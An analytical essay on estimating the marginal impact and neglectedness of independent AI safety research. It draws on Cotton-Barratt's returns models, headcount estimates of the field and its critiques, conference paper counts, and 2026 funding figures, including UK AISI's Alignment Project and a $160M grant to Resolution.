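# The marginal impact of independent AI safety research, and how to estimate its neglectedness

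## What the question asks and how an estimate is built

AI safety research is work on keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The worst such harm is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Some of the research happens inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and some happens outside them. The marginal impact of the outside research is the difference one more unit makes, given everything already under way. A unit can be a year of one researcher's work, or a grant that pays for it.

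Donors, governments and people choosing careers all need some estimate of how much an additional researcher would add. The good that the whole field has done so far is a poor guide to this, because a new recruit can add almost nothing to a field that has achieved a great deal, or a lot to one that has achieved little.

Independent research here means research by non-profits, universities, public institutes and individuals living on grants. People in the field also use "independent researcher" more narrowly, for someone with no institution, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. For example, a public institute with a hundred staff does independent research, but none of its staff are independent researchers in the narrow sense.

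The work also differs in its aim. Technical alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Societal alignment means arranging institutions, incentives and agreements so that AI development and use benefit people at large, even when each system does what its operator wants.

### Three ratios

Most attempts to estimate marginal impact start from a framework with three factors: importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a non-profit that gives career advice, credits the first version to the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the later development partly to staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. One of those staff was Owen Cotton-Barratt. Pablo (2022), in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, attributes the quantitative version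 to him and dates it to late 2014, with these definitions:

- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. In the talk *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) conceded that splitting the quantity this way is mathematically trivial, but defended it because people can interpret and measure the pieces more easily than the whole. Neglectedness is then one divided by the total amount of work. It reflects diminishing returns, which he illustrated by remarking that the first book on superintelligence was a big deal compared with the 101st.

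He also noted that "high priority" can mean either that the world should spend a lot on a problem in total or that the next person or dollar would do the most good there. A problem can rank high in the first sense and low in the second because plenty of people already work on it.

The cancelling only works if all three factors describe the same problem, and in many estimates they don't. *ITN 201*, an essay on the pitfalls of such calculations, describes a common mismatch, in which someone uses a broad problem for importance but counts only a narrow kind of work for neglectedness. In AI, this would mean using the whole risk from AI for importance but counting only the researchers at non-profits for neglectedness. Safety teams inside frontier developers work on much of the same problem, so they belong in the count too. Someone who thinks outsiders can do a job that insiders cannot, such as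 publishing a finding that embarrasses a company, can fairly count the outsiders alone, but then has to reduce the importance to the part of the risk that this job affects.

### The doubling model

To get a number out of the framework, some assumption has to link work to results. Let R be the remaining risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, and let N be the cumulative researcher-years spent on reducing it, a researcher-year being one researcher's full-time work for one year. A simple model is

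R = R₀ × N^(−k)

where R₀ is the risk when N = 1 and k is a constant that expresses tractability. Doubling N multiplies the risk by 2^(−k). If each doubling removes 5% of whatever risk remains, then 2^(−k) = 0.95, and so k = ln(1/0.95) ÷ ln 2 = 0.0513 ÷ 0.693 = 0.074.

The effect of one more researcher-year is the slope of this curve, dR/dN = −k × R₀ × N^(−k−1) = −kR/N. One more researcher-year therefore reduces the risk by about kR/N.

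If N = 10,000 and R = 10%, both round numbers for illustration, the next researcher-year removes 0.074 × 0.10 ÷ 10,000, or about three quarters of a millionth. In this calculation, R is the importance, k (0.074) is the tractability and 1/N is the neglectedness.

Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, arrived at the same form by asking what extra research is worth when nobody knows how hard a problem is. He got a benefit of kB/z, where B is the benefit of having a solution this year rather than next and z is the resources spent so far. He had not set out to reproduce the informal three-factor model, so he took the match as some evidence that the model is robust.

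The reasoning behind it comes from *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the Global Priorities Project's first post in the same series. The post assumes that a problem is solved once the resources spent on it reach a threshold D, and that spending less achieves nothing. Nobody knows D, even to within a factor of ten. If belief about D is spread evenly over a logarithmic scale between x and y, the chance of success by the time resources reach z is log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x). Each doubling of z then adds the same chance of success, so returns are logarithmic and each extra unit of resources adds less than the one before.

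A second version in that post drops the upper bound and uses a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail of very hard cases. After z units of work without success, the chance that the next unit succeeds is α/z, where α sets the thickness of the tail. This is the doubling model with α in place of k.

This helps explain the 5%. Suppose someone gives even odds that a thousand times as much work as has been done so far would solve the problem. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so a 50% chance spread evenly over them is 5% per doubling. Cotton-Barratt used nearly this belief as an example and set k at 1/15, or 0.067. A more hopeful person, who expects a two-thirds chance of success within a hundredfold increase, gets a k of about 0.145, or twice the doubling model's figure. Because k depends on the logarithm of the increase in work, large disagreements about difficulty have a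 much smaller effect on it. Cotton-Barratt concluded that tractability seldom changes an answer by more than a factor of about ten, except for problems that are probably impossible or certainly not solvable soon. People still disagree about whether AI alignment is one of these exceptions, and applying the formula more carefully can't settle that.

Other fields also provide some evidence. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, cited the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who found in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States show a similar pattern. Manufacturing is a closer parallel to the doubling model, since each doubling of output tends to cut the cost of a product by a fixed percentage. Cotton-Barratt explained this by assuming that each improvement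 removes a share of the cost that the others leave. The equivalent assumption for AI risk is that each safety advance removes a share of the risk that the others leave. That is plausible for some kinds of work, but nobody can observe the amount of risk.

### Average and marginal impact

Dividing what the field has achieved by the amount of work done in it gives the average impact of that work. Under logarithmic returns, this average overestimates what a new researcher will achieve, because early work achieved more than the same amount of work does now.

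In the example, where R = 10% at N = 10,000, the modeled risk at N = 1 is 19.8%. The 9,999 researcher-years in between reduced the risk by 9.8 percentage points, which is an average reduction in probability of about 0.0000098 per researcher-year. The next researcher-year reduces it by 0.00000074, so the average is about 13 times the marginal figure.

The 13 is not a fixed property of the field, though. It depends on where the counting starts:

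| Count begins at N = | Risk at that point | Average reduction per researcher-year since | Average ÷ marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8% | 0.0000098 | 13 |
| 100 | 14.1% | 0.0000041 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 11.9% | 0.0000021 | 2.8 |
| 5,000 | 10.5% | 0.0000011 | 1.4 |

Every row uses the same current risk, current total and 5%. Only the starting point differs, and it is largely arbitrary because nobody can say which essay or workshop was the first researcher-year of AI safety. The count cannot start at zero, where the formula is undefined. The marginal figure doesn't depend on the starting point, because it uses only the present R, the present N and k. Anyone who argues from the field's track record to the value of joining it should say which years that record covers.

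### When logarithmic returns fail

Logarithmic returns are what a person should expect when they know very little. With more knowledge the curve changes shape.

Thresholds are the clearest case. The Global Priorities Project post describes a project that combines a task of unknown difficulty with a predictable chore that takes 1,000 units of work. The project can't be finished with less than 1,000 units, and the chance of success may then rise steeply. Another project might have a slow but certain method that takes 100,000 units, so success becomes very likely around that point. Passing a particular law, or getting a test ready before a particular model comes out, may be closer to a threshold than to a smooth curve.

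Teams can also have thresholds. 80,000 Hours considers diminishing returns the norm for whole problem areas, but allows that returns may increase at very small scales, and that this is more likely within organisations than across a field. If a group needs five people before it can evaluate a frontier model, hiring the fourth doesn't yet make evaluation possible, so the fifth appears to account for the whole result. A donor deciding whether to fund the fourth hire has to judge how likely the fifth is to follow, and kR/N doesn't include that probability.

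80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. If one researcher in a hundred produces a hundred times as much as each of the others, that person accounts for about half the total output, and the mean is about twice the median. The model's "one more researcher-year" is a year of the mean researcher's work, so a typical recruit would be worth about half the calculated figure and the rare one about fifty times it. Exceptional discoveries cause a similar problem. The argument that a whole field shows logarithmic returns depends on no single result being much bigger than the next biggest. Where one is, Cotton-Barratt recommended returning to the model of a single problem with unknown difficulty.

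The age of the field also matters. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors with the number of all contributors and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in new ones. If results grow with the square root of effort, the next unit of effort is worth exactly half the average unit, rather than a thirteenth. AI safety is young enough that the square-root relation is a serious possibility, although, as Cotton-Barratt notes, the number of notable contributors is a rough proxy for progress.

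Finally, the work in question may be unable to reduce some of the risk. *ITN 201* argues, for example, that no amount of investment in technical alignment could bring the danger from rogue AI agents close to zero. The doubling model doesn't include such a limit, so enough doublings shrink the risk to nothing. If technical research cannot affect half of a 10% risk, the R in kR/N should be 5% for that research, which halves its marginal value.

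### Cumulative work and current headcount

N is a running total of researcher-years. Confusing it with the number of people who work in the field today can throw an estimate off by a factor of ten.

Suppose 1,000 people work on the problem now and the running total is 10,000 researcher-years. Using 1,000 in the formula instead of 10,000 gives 0.0000074 for the next researcher-year, ten times the correct figure. This mistake is easy to make because people publish headcounts. 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness by current annual spending and current full-time staff. That is consistent if tractability means the effect of doubling current effort, but not if the 5% refers to doubling the cumulative total. Doubling the staff for one year would add 1,000 researcher-years to the 10,000, a 10% increase, which in the model cuts the remaining risk by 0.7%, not 5%.

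When only the current figure is available, one can roughly convert it into a cumulative total. Cotton-Barratt showed that if a field has grown at a constant yearly rate f, the total so far is the current year's amount divided by 1 − 1/(1+f), which is close to the current amount divided by f when growth is slow. A field of 1,000 people has accumulated 11,000 researcher-years if it grew at 10% a year, but only 3,000 if it grew at 50%. Headcount is therefore a less misleading measure in a fast-growing field, where most of the work is recent.

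Even the running total may be the wrong divisor, because AI safety work has to be done before the systems that need it arrive. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, with such a deadline, the marginal chance of success is proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work anyone will do before the deadline, past and future. If 40,000 more researcher-years are on the way, the divisor in the example is 50,000. Allowing for the lower risk by then, the next researcher-year lowers the risk by about 0.00000013, between a fifth and a sixth of the earlier figure.

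This assumes that work today has no effect on how much work others do later. The same paper also considers the opposite assumption, that a field 1% larger today stays 1% larger from then on, which makes the divisor past work alone again. Cotton-Barratt used both versions to compare safety research aimed at AI arriving within twenty years with research aimed at a later arrival, with median inputs taken from a handful of colleagues. The first version favoured the early scenario by about three to one, and the second favoured the later one by about 1.5 to one. He thought the truth lay between them. The result therefore depends heavily on whether a new researcher draws others in, which is hard to measure and which few estimates include.

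### From a researcher-year to an estimate

The figure kR/N is the effect of a fully additional researcher-year, but most researcher-years are only partly additional. The counterfactual share is the part of a person's or grant's output that would not have happened without them. If a research institute would otherwise have hired someone 80% as productive, the person it does hire adds 20% of a year's output in that job. The field also gains most of the other 80% if the runner-up does safety research elsewhere, but not if they take a job in advertising. Similarly, if a project has a 60% chance of finding other money, its funder can claim about 40% of the project's output, plus whatever good the other funder does with the money it keeps.

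Research that one person leaves undone is often done later by someone else, so doing it now may only bring the result forward. Cotton-Barratt gave this as the reason that the average value of research is not enough to decide what to fund. When there is a deadline, getting a result two years sooner is worth a great deal if it would otherwise have come a year too late, but may be worth very little if it would have arrived in time anyway. Other funders can also react. Cotton-Barratt assumed for simplicity that they do not, but noted that early money may attract more money and, over the long run, may displace some.

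Two terms remain. The stakes are the value of avoiding the catastrophe, which depends on who counts and on how long the future would otherwise last. The cost is what the unit of work takes up, usually salary and overheads. The whole chain is then

good done per dollar = risk × proportional reduction from the extra work × counterfactual share × stakes ÷ cost

With the numbers above, the risk is 0.10 and the proportional reduction, k/N, is 0.0000074. The other inputs are placeholders: a counterfactual share of one half, stakes of 8 billion lives (everyone now alive and nobody later) and a cost of $200,000 for the year. The product is about 3,000 lives saved in expectation, at around $70 each. That cost is startlingly low, which is a reason to doubt the inputs before getting enthusiastic about the result. Replacing the 5% per doubling with 0.5%, which no evidence rules out, raises the cost to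 about $700 per life. Also using the 50,000 researcher-years expected by the deadline raises it to about $3,500. Counting future generations would lower it, possibly by many orders of magnitude.

Because the terms multiply, a tenfold error in any one of them makes the answer wrong by a factor of ten, and errors in several can compound. 80,000 Hours says it is reasonably confident that one problem is a better choice than another only when their scores differ by a factor of about a hundred. The second term can also be negative, since some research may speed up the dangers it is meant to reduce. In that case, higher stakes increase the expected harm.

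## How many people already work on AI safety

Neglectedness depends on how many people already work on a problem, and nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives one of the more detailed estimates. It counts full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half-time count as one. In 2022, McAleese estimated that there were about 300 FTEs in technical AI safety research and 100 in non-technical work (policy, governance and advocacy). His estimates for 2025 are about 600 and 500, respectively.

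### How McAleese counted

He listed organisations and estimated the staff of each after looking at its team page, LinkedIn and recent publications. He describes these estimates as intuitive guesses. The technical list has 70 organisations and 629 FTEs, or 604 FTEs without the three organisations that had closed or stopped technical work by 2025. The largest entries are the UK government's AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40 and the non-profit evaluator METR with 31. The non-technical list has 49 organisations and 500 FTEs.

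Four frontier developers (Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta) account for 90 of the 604. If that's right, about 85% of technical safety research is independent.

McAleese then added up the staff for each year since 2010 and fitted curves to the totals. An exponential curve with growth of 21% a year fitted the technical FTEs best. He fitted a straight line to the non-technical FTEs and reported growth of roughly 30% a year, but that figure is approximate because a straight line has no constant percentage growth.

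His 2025 list is more thorough than his 2022 list, so some of the apparent newcomers were probably already working in 2022 and he missed them. Comparing the two headcounts directly gives faster growth, at 26% a year for technical work and 71% for non-technical work. Working backwards from 604 technical FTEs in 2025 at 21% a year gives about 340 in 2022, not 300.

### Objections to the count

One reader noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese removed the duplicate, and the entry is now 30. The correction barely changed the active total, which fell from 620 to 604, but three different figures for one organisation suggest that each estimate is rough.

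Commenters had more doubts about the figures for the companies. One was surprised that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had so few people, and another thought that DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40, rather than the 30 listed. McAleese replied that he had worked partly from the companies' research agendas and publications, and had included only teams working full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He accepted that his estimates might be too low, because the companies had grown quickly and many of their staff may work on safety some of the time.

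A partial count from 2026 suggests that McAleese's estimate was far too low. Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) estimated how many people at the leading companies work on safety. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short commentary on the column, gives her figures as roughly 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of them are at OpenAI, where McAleese had 15 technical and 10 non-technical FTEs. Replacing his 85 technical FTEs at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic with 373 would raise the technical total by almost half, from 604 to 892, and cut the independent share to under 60%. That correction is probably too big because, as Mentat points out, the column's figure isn't based on a clear definition of safety work, and it may well include people who moderate content or write usage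 policies.

Another critic argued that McAleese's present count is probably too low by 50 to 100%, because his earlier count missed people who had already been working for years. McAleese's 2022 estimate put the number of technical safety researchers in 2016 below 50, while his 2025 estimate puts it above 100. McAleese thought that the revision came partly from a longer list of organisations and partly from a change in method. The 2022 version assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily to its current size. The 2025 version uses each organisation's current staff for every year of its existence, so it counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind from 2010 onwards.

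His published table makes it possible to check this. The ten organisations that existed by 2016 have 108 FTEs between them under the new method, but about 34 under the old assumption of steady growth from one person. The change of method is therefore enough to explain the whole 2016 revision, which removes the main support for the critic's 50 to 100% figure. The old assumption also gives about 25 people for 2015, which is consistent with another commenter, Daniel, who was around at the time and guessed at most 30.

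There is still some sign of an undercount. The 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, but McAleese found 604, 25% more. The change of method can't explain that gap, because both methods use current staff for the current year.

Outside the companies, the list's figures are too low for some groups and too high for others. It puts the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group, at 10, but a researcher there estimated 18. It puts Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at 25, but someone there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was specifically about the risks of transformative AI.

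### Counting people outside the safety organisations

A list of safety organisations leaves out people who do safety research elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* cites the 1,100 total but calls it a likely undercount for this reason, and estimates that "a few thousand" people now work on major AI risks. It doesn't show how it arrived at that figure. It also notes that not all of these people work on the article's subject, AI systems that try to gain power in pursuit of their own goals.

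It is also unclear who counts as a safety researcher inside the companies. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) has a category called iterative alignment, which covers adjusting a model's behaviour by optimising its outputs. At most companies, the teams that turn a raw model into a finished product do this, and Arb Research put their number at over 500 FTEs "in some sense". If they count as safety researchers, this one category is nearly as large as McAleese's whole technical list. A company would need most of these people even if it had no interest in catastrophic risk, since a model that ignores instructions is hard to sell. One of the main disagreements in the field is whether their work also makes a much more capable system safer.

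Papers are easier to count than people. A project released in 2026 used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. The model labelled each paper, based on its title and abstract, as AI safety or as a neighbouring subject such as fairness, factual reliability or general capabilities.

| Year | Papers on AI safety | All papers accepted | Safety papers per 1,000 accepted |
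|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 3.3 |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 7.1 |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 6.6 |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 9.6 |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 15.3 |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 41.5 |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 60.7 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 83.4 |

Between 2022 and 2025 the number of safety papers grew about fifteenfold, while McAleese's technical headcount doubled. Some of that gap may come from safety researchers who used to write blog posts and now submit to conferences, but most of it seems to come from people who were never on his list. The project searched the papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found links in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 papers it could check from 2026. It may have missed about a tenth of the links, which is far too few to change the overall result.

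These numbers are hard to convert into a count of researchers. A paper may have one author or twenty, and the numbers leave out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears. The project also didn't try to score how much a paper bears on existential catastrophe. It found that language models were poor at judging this and that people sometimes disagreed.

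The field looks much larger under a looser definition. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project, found about 45,000 safety-related articles published between 2018 and 2023, while the conference project found 215 for 2019 to 2023. ETO searched far more journals and conferences, and deliberately included anything commonly linked to AI safety or security. Even so, safety made up only about 2% of the AI research in its data.

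### Academic work that helps by accident

Some research may reduce the risk although its authors have no such aim. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, tried to estimate how much of this academics produce. Work on making systems robust to noise, or on making their reasoning visible, has ordinary scientific and commercial uses, and it may also help people control a much more advanced system. He estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and calculated the safety-relevant share of their work as

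SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities, meaning what systems can do.
- S is the share that goes into short-term safety, meaning the safety of present systems.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety, meaning control of far more advanced systems.

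Leech multiplied SR by the number of academics and discounted the result by 80%, so that five units of this adjacent work equal one unit of dedicated work. He concluded that academics' contribution is at least the same order of magnitude as that of the dedicated field, in which he included the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI.

The result is sensitive to its inputs. With made-up inputs of 90,000 academics, C at 80%, S at 5%, CS at 5% and SL at 10%, SR is 0.9%, or 810 academics, who are worth 162 dedicated researchers after the discount. Raising CS to 20% and SL to 30% makes SR 6.3% and the final figure 1,134, which is seven times as high. Neither set of inputs looks absurd. SL matters most because it multiplies both terms. If making present systems safe turns out to have nothing to do with controlling advanced ones, SL is zero and so is the whole contribution, as Leech acknowledged.

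Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, replied that the core problems probably need people who are deliberately trying to solve them. He gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right about the relative contributions. Leech had listed nine useful academic results from about two decades, and Shlegeris pointed out that, by Leech's own account, two results from dedicated researchers in 2019 alone seemed more significant. Leech answered that the nine were just the ones he had come across. Another commenter was unsure whether relevant research is 10% or 98% less useful when the researchers don't know about the risk. Leech had used a discount of 80%. A 98% discount would shrink his estimate of the academic contribution to a tenth, and a 10% discount would make it four and a half times as large.

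Shlegeris also estimated that dedicated researchers do something like 70% of the work, weighted by value, which makes total effort about 1.4 times the dedicated effort. If Leech is right that dedicated researchers and everyone else contribute about equally, the total is twice the dedicated effort. The dispute is therefore over whether to multiply the estimated value of one more researcher by 0.7 or by 0.5, which is a small disagreement by the standards of this subject. Leech later said he thought his numbers were wrong but his argument was sound.

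### What a larger count does to the estimate

Dividing the whole risk of catastrophe by only the people at self-described AI safety organisations makes the next researcher look more valuable than they are. *ITN 201* warns about this mismatch. The table estimates the size of the error using the doubling model, in which each doubling removes 5% of the remaining risk. If technical work has grown at 21% a year and non-technical work at 30%, McAleese's count of 1,104 FTEs implies about 5,600 researcher-years so far. The table uses a 10% risk of catastrophe, as before, and assumes that work by any people he missed grew at similar rates.

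| Size of the field | FTEs now | Researcher-years so far | Risk removed by the next researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's count | 1,104 | 5,600 | 1.3 in a million |
| 50% larger | 1,656 | 8,500 | 0.87 in a million |
| Twice as large | 2,208 | 11,300 | 0.66 in a million |
| Three times as large | 3,312 | 16,900 | 0.44 in a million |

The bottom row roughly matches 80,000 Hours' estimate of a "few thousand". Tripling the count, with the risk and the researcher unchanged, cuts the estimated marginal impact to a third, from 1.3 to 0.44 in a million.

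That assumes the extra 2,208 people are as useful per head as the ones on McAleese's list. If Leech's 80% discount applied to all of them, they would add the equivalent of only 442 people, and the marginal impact would fall to about 71% of the original figure rather than to a third of it.

The growth rate is wrong in the other direction, because giving organisations their current staff in every past year makes the early field look bigger than it was and growth look slower. If technical work grew 21% a year to reach 604 FTEs, the total is about 3,500 researcher-years. If it instead started from Daniel's 30 people in 2015, it grew about 35% a year and the total is about 2,300. A smaller total makes the next year of work more valuable. McAleese may therefore count too few people now and too many in the past, and the two errors partly cancel.

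Either a broad count or a narrow one can give a sensible answer, as long as the other factors match it. The 80,000 Hours framework usually counts only people deliberately working on the problem, and accounts for everyone else's effort by lowering the problem's tractability, the score for how easily more effort would solve it. Suppose the full field is three times the size of this direct effort. Doubling the direct effort then increases the total by only a third, which removes about 2% of the risk instead of 5%. Dividing by the narrow count with this lower tractability gives roughly 0.5 in a million, close to the 0.44 from the broad count. The two would match exactly for a small increase in effort instead of a doubling. Dividing by the narrow count while keeping the 5% inflates the answer.

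Another option is to narrow the importance to match. If power-seeking AI is half the total risk and half the people work on it, the marginal figure doesn't change, but it does if the share of people differs from the share of risk. A commenter on Leech's model observed that some parts of AI safety can substitute for one another, while others are all necessary, so a big field can still be missing something essential. The conference project found 657 papers on interpretability but only 9 on control, which aims to get useful work out of AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert their safeguards. Some control research appears outside conferences, but if both subjects are necessary, the total of 2,328 safety papers is a poor guide to the value of the next person to work on control.

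Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours replied to Leech that almost every problem benefits from work people do for other reasons, so it would be unfair to count such work only for AI safety. If indirect work triples the total for every cause, each cause's marginal value falls to a third and their order stays the same. But Todd expected the correction to be larger for causes that look very small. For example, if one cause has 1,000 direct workers and 2,000 indirect ones, and another has a million of each, the first looks 1,000 times as neglected as the second when only direct workers are counted, but about 670 times as neglected when indirect workers are included. Todd thought AI safety would probably lose some ground to climate change after this correction, but perhaps none to a field as small as global priorities research.

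Leech agreed that the ranking might still hold, but thought the absolute level mattered too. Anyone deciding whether to move into the field needs to know whether thousands of other capable people are about to do the same.

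## What an additional grant buys after the funding growth of 2026

Funding for AI safety grew much faster in 2026 than the number of people working on it, which had been growing by roughly 20 to 30% a year. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists what the main funders give. It is published by Manifund, a platform where donors choose among public project proposals. The figures below come from the 1 November 2026 version, and Manifund calls many of them best guesses.

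| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the 2026 figure rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Its budget for all catastrophic risks, not only AI |
| OpenAI Foundation (non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI) | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate; the foundation has published no list of these grants |
| Longview Philanthropy (adviser to large donors) | $60M | $200M | A target in hiring material that Longview later took down |
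| Macroscopic (Swiss non-profit) | $30M | $100M | An upper limit for all its causes, including animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation (pools money from several donors) | not listed | $100M | Money it plans to "mobilize", with over $60M so far in August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | Expected payments from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons (new joint fund) | $0 | $45M | Expected size of its first round |
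| Six smaller funders | $32M | $93M | Various |
| Total | $566M | $1.85B | |

Total funding rises by a factor of 3.3. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated Longview's 2026 figure at $350M by extrapolating from the first half of the year. Its compiler also noted that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had all been in the field for a long time, so the growth did not come from newly persuaded funders.

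Some of the money is counted in more than one row. The Long-Term Future Fund, a source of small grants, closed in August 2026 and put about $2M into Lightcone Commons and $0.9M into its own successor. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants, gets part of its money from Coefficient. These overlaps are small, because removing Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the successor fund would lower the 2026 total by $68M, or less than 4%.

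A bigger problem is that the two columns measure slightly different things. Coefficient's $409M combines its AI fund with a smaller fund for catastrophic risks in general, while the $1B may include work on other dangers that the 2025 figure leaves out. The OpenAI Foundation's programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effect on young people as well as model safety. Some grants also cover several years. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a $36M grant from Coefficient to the non-profit Redwood Research, while Manifund reports more than $70M over two years. The two figures agree if Stan's covers one year.

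A stricter count gives much less growth than a tripling, which is the optimistic end of the range. Coefficient's public database showed $287M of grants for 2026, and three large grants missing from it add about $240M. The total comes to $871M if we add the $130M that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising in June, $60M from Astralis and $64M from SFF, and assume Longview and Macroscopic stayed at their 2025 levels. That is 1.6 times the $534M the same funders gave in 2025. The 2026 total is surely too low, because the database lags and two months of the year remained.

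### What tripling does to the next dollar

Tripling annual funding would cut the value of the next dollar to a third if only the current year's spending counted, but the doubling model uses the cumulative total, which rises by less. Let *a* be the funding in 2025. Cotton-Barratt's conversion from current to cumulative effort then gives the following, if funding in 2026 is 3*a*:

| Yearly growth up to 2025 | Total by end of 2025 | Total by end of 2026 | Value of the next dollar, compared with a year earlier |
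|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6*a* | 9*a* | 67% |
| 50% | 3*a* | 6*a* | 50% |
| 100% | 2*a* | 5*a* | 40% |

Part of this fall would have happened even without the growth in 2026. If annual funding had grown by 50% a year up to 2025 and then stayed flat, the total would still have risen from 3*a* to 4*a*, and the next dollar would have been worth a quarter less.

The smaller drop is also temporary. If funding stays at 3*a* for another year, the total in the middle row reaches 9*a* at the end of 2027, and the next dollar is then worth a third of what it was at the end of 2025. A donor who expects the new funding to continue, and who thinks all work before some deadline counts equally, should apply most of that discount now.

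The calculation is based on a dollar always buying the same amount of research. That was a fair simplification when most grants paid salaries, but two of the largest recent programmes show how differently the same money can be spent.

### Sixty grants from the Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15M from governments, charities and companies. By February 2026 the fund had £27M, including £5.6M from OpenAI, and UK AISI announced the first awards in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

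UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It judged each on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty applicants won grants, about 7% of all applicants and 59% of the shortlist.

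UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports grants from £50,000 to £1M. The average is £450,000, calculated by dividing the fund by the number of projects. Four of the smaller grants were for $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, according to CIFAR's *Four new Canadian research projects join the UK-led international AI Alignment Project*. Recipients can also get computing power and advice from UK AISI's researchers.

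OpenAI argued in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that developers are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of research. It wanted outsiders to pursue theoretical and "uncorrelated" work in case today's main methods stop working on more capable systems. It said its money would fund more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. At the average grant size, £5.6M pays for about 12 of the 60 projects.

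If the board funded the best proposals first, those 12 were nearest the cut-off, and OpenAI's contribution added their expected value. At the average grant size, another £18M would have covered the 41 shortlisted projects that got nothing, though some of them may have been rejected on merit rather than for lack of money.

Whether this funding matters depends on a few projects doing very well. At $200,000 per researcher-year, £27M (about $36M) pays for about 180 researcher-years. Assuming a 10% risk of catastrophe and the 5,600 researcher-years estimated from McAleese's count, the doubling model gives an expected risk reduction of 0.024 percentage points for that much work. A 1-in-40 chance that one of the sixty projects removes a tenth of the risk would give about the same expected reduction.

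Reducing the risk is still difficult for a single project. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, for example, are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce. For their grant to reduce the risk, the method has to work on large models, the extra predictability has to help with safety, and a developer has to use it.

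The programme has the advantage of drawing in people who would otherwise be doing something else. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study incentives and information, would presumably have gone on doing economics without the grant. Their counterfactual share is therefore likely to be higher than that of an alignment researcher who had three other offers of funding.

UK AISI said in February that applications for a second round of the Alignment Project would open in the summer. It now says on the project's website that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. By the time the website changed, some of the project's team had left to start their own organisation.

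### One grant of $160M

Resolution is a non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving, previously UK AISI's chief scientist. Its other founders come from his alignment team there and from Timaeus, a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108M and another $52M that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The full $160M is more than the $157M that Manifund shows for all the other funders together in 2025.

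Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution aims to find reasons to expect that good behaviour in training and testing will carry over to situations nobody can control. Its founders plan a range of theoretical and experimental projects. They concede that all of these could fail, but hope that success in any one would raise confidence. They also think it would be useful to find obstacles that show alignment is hard.

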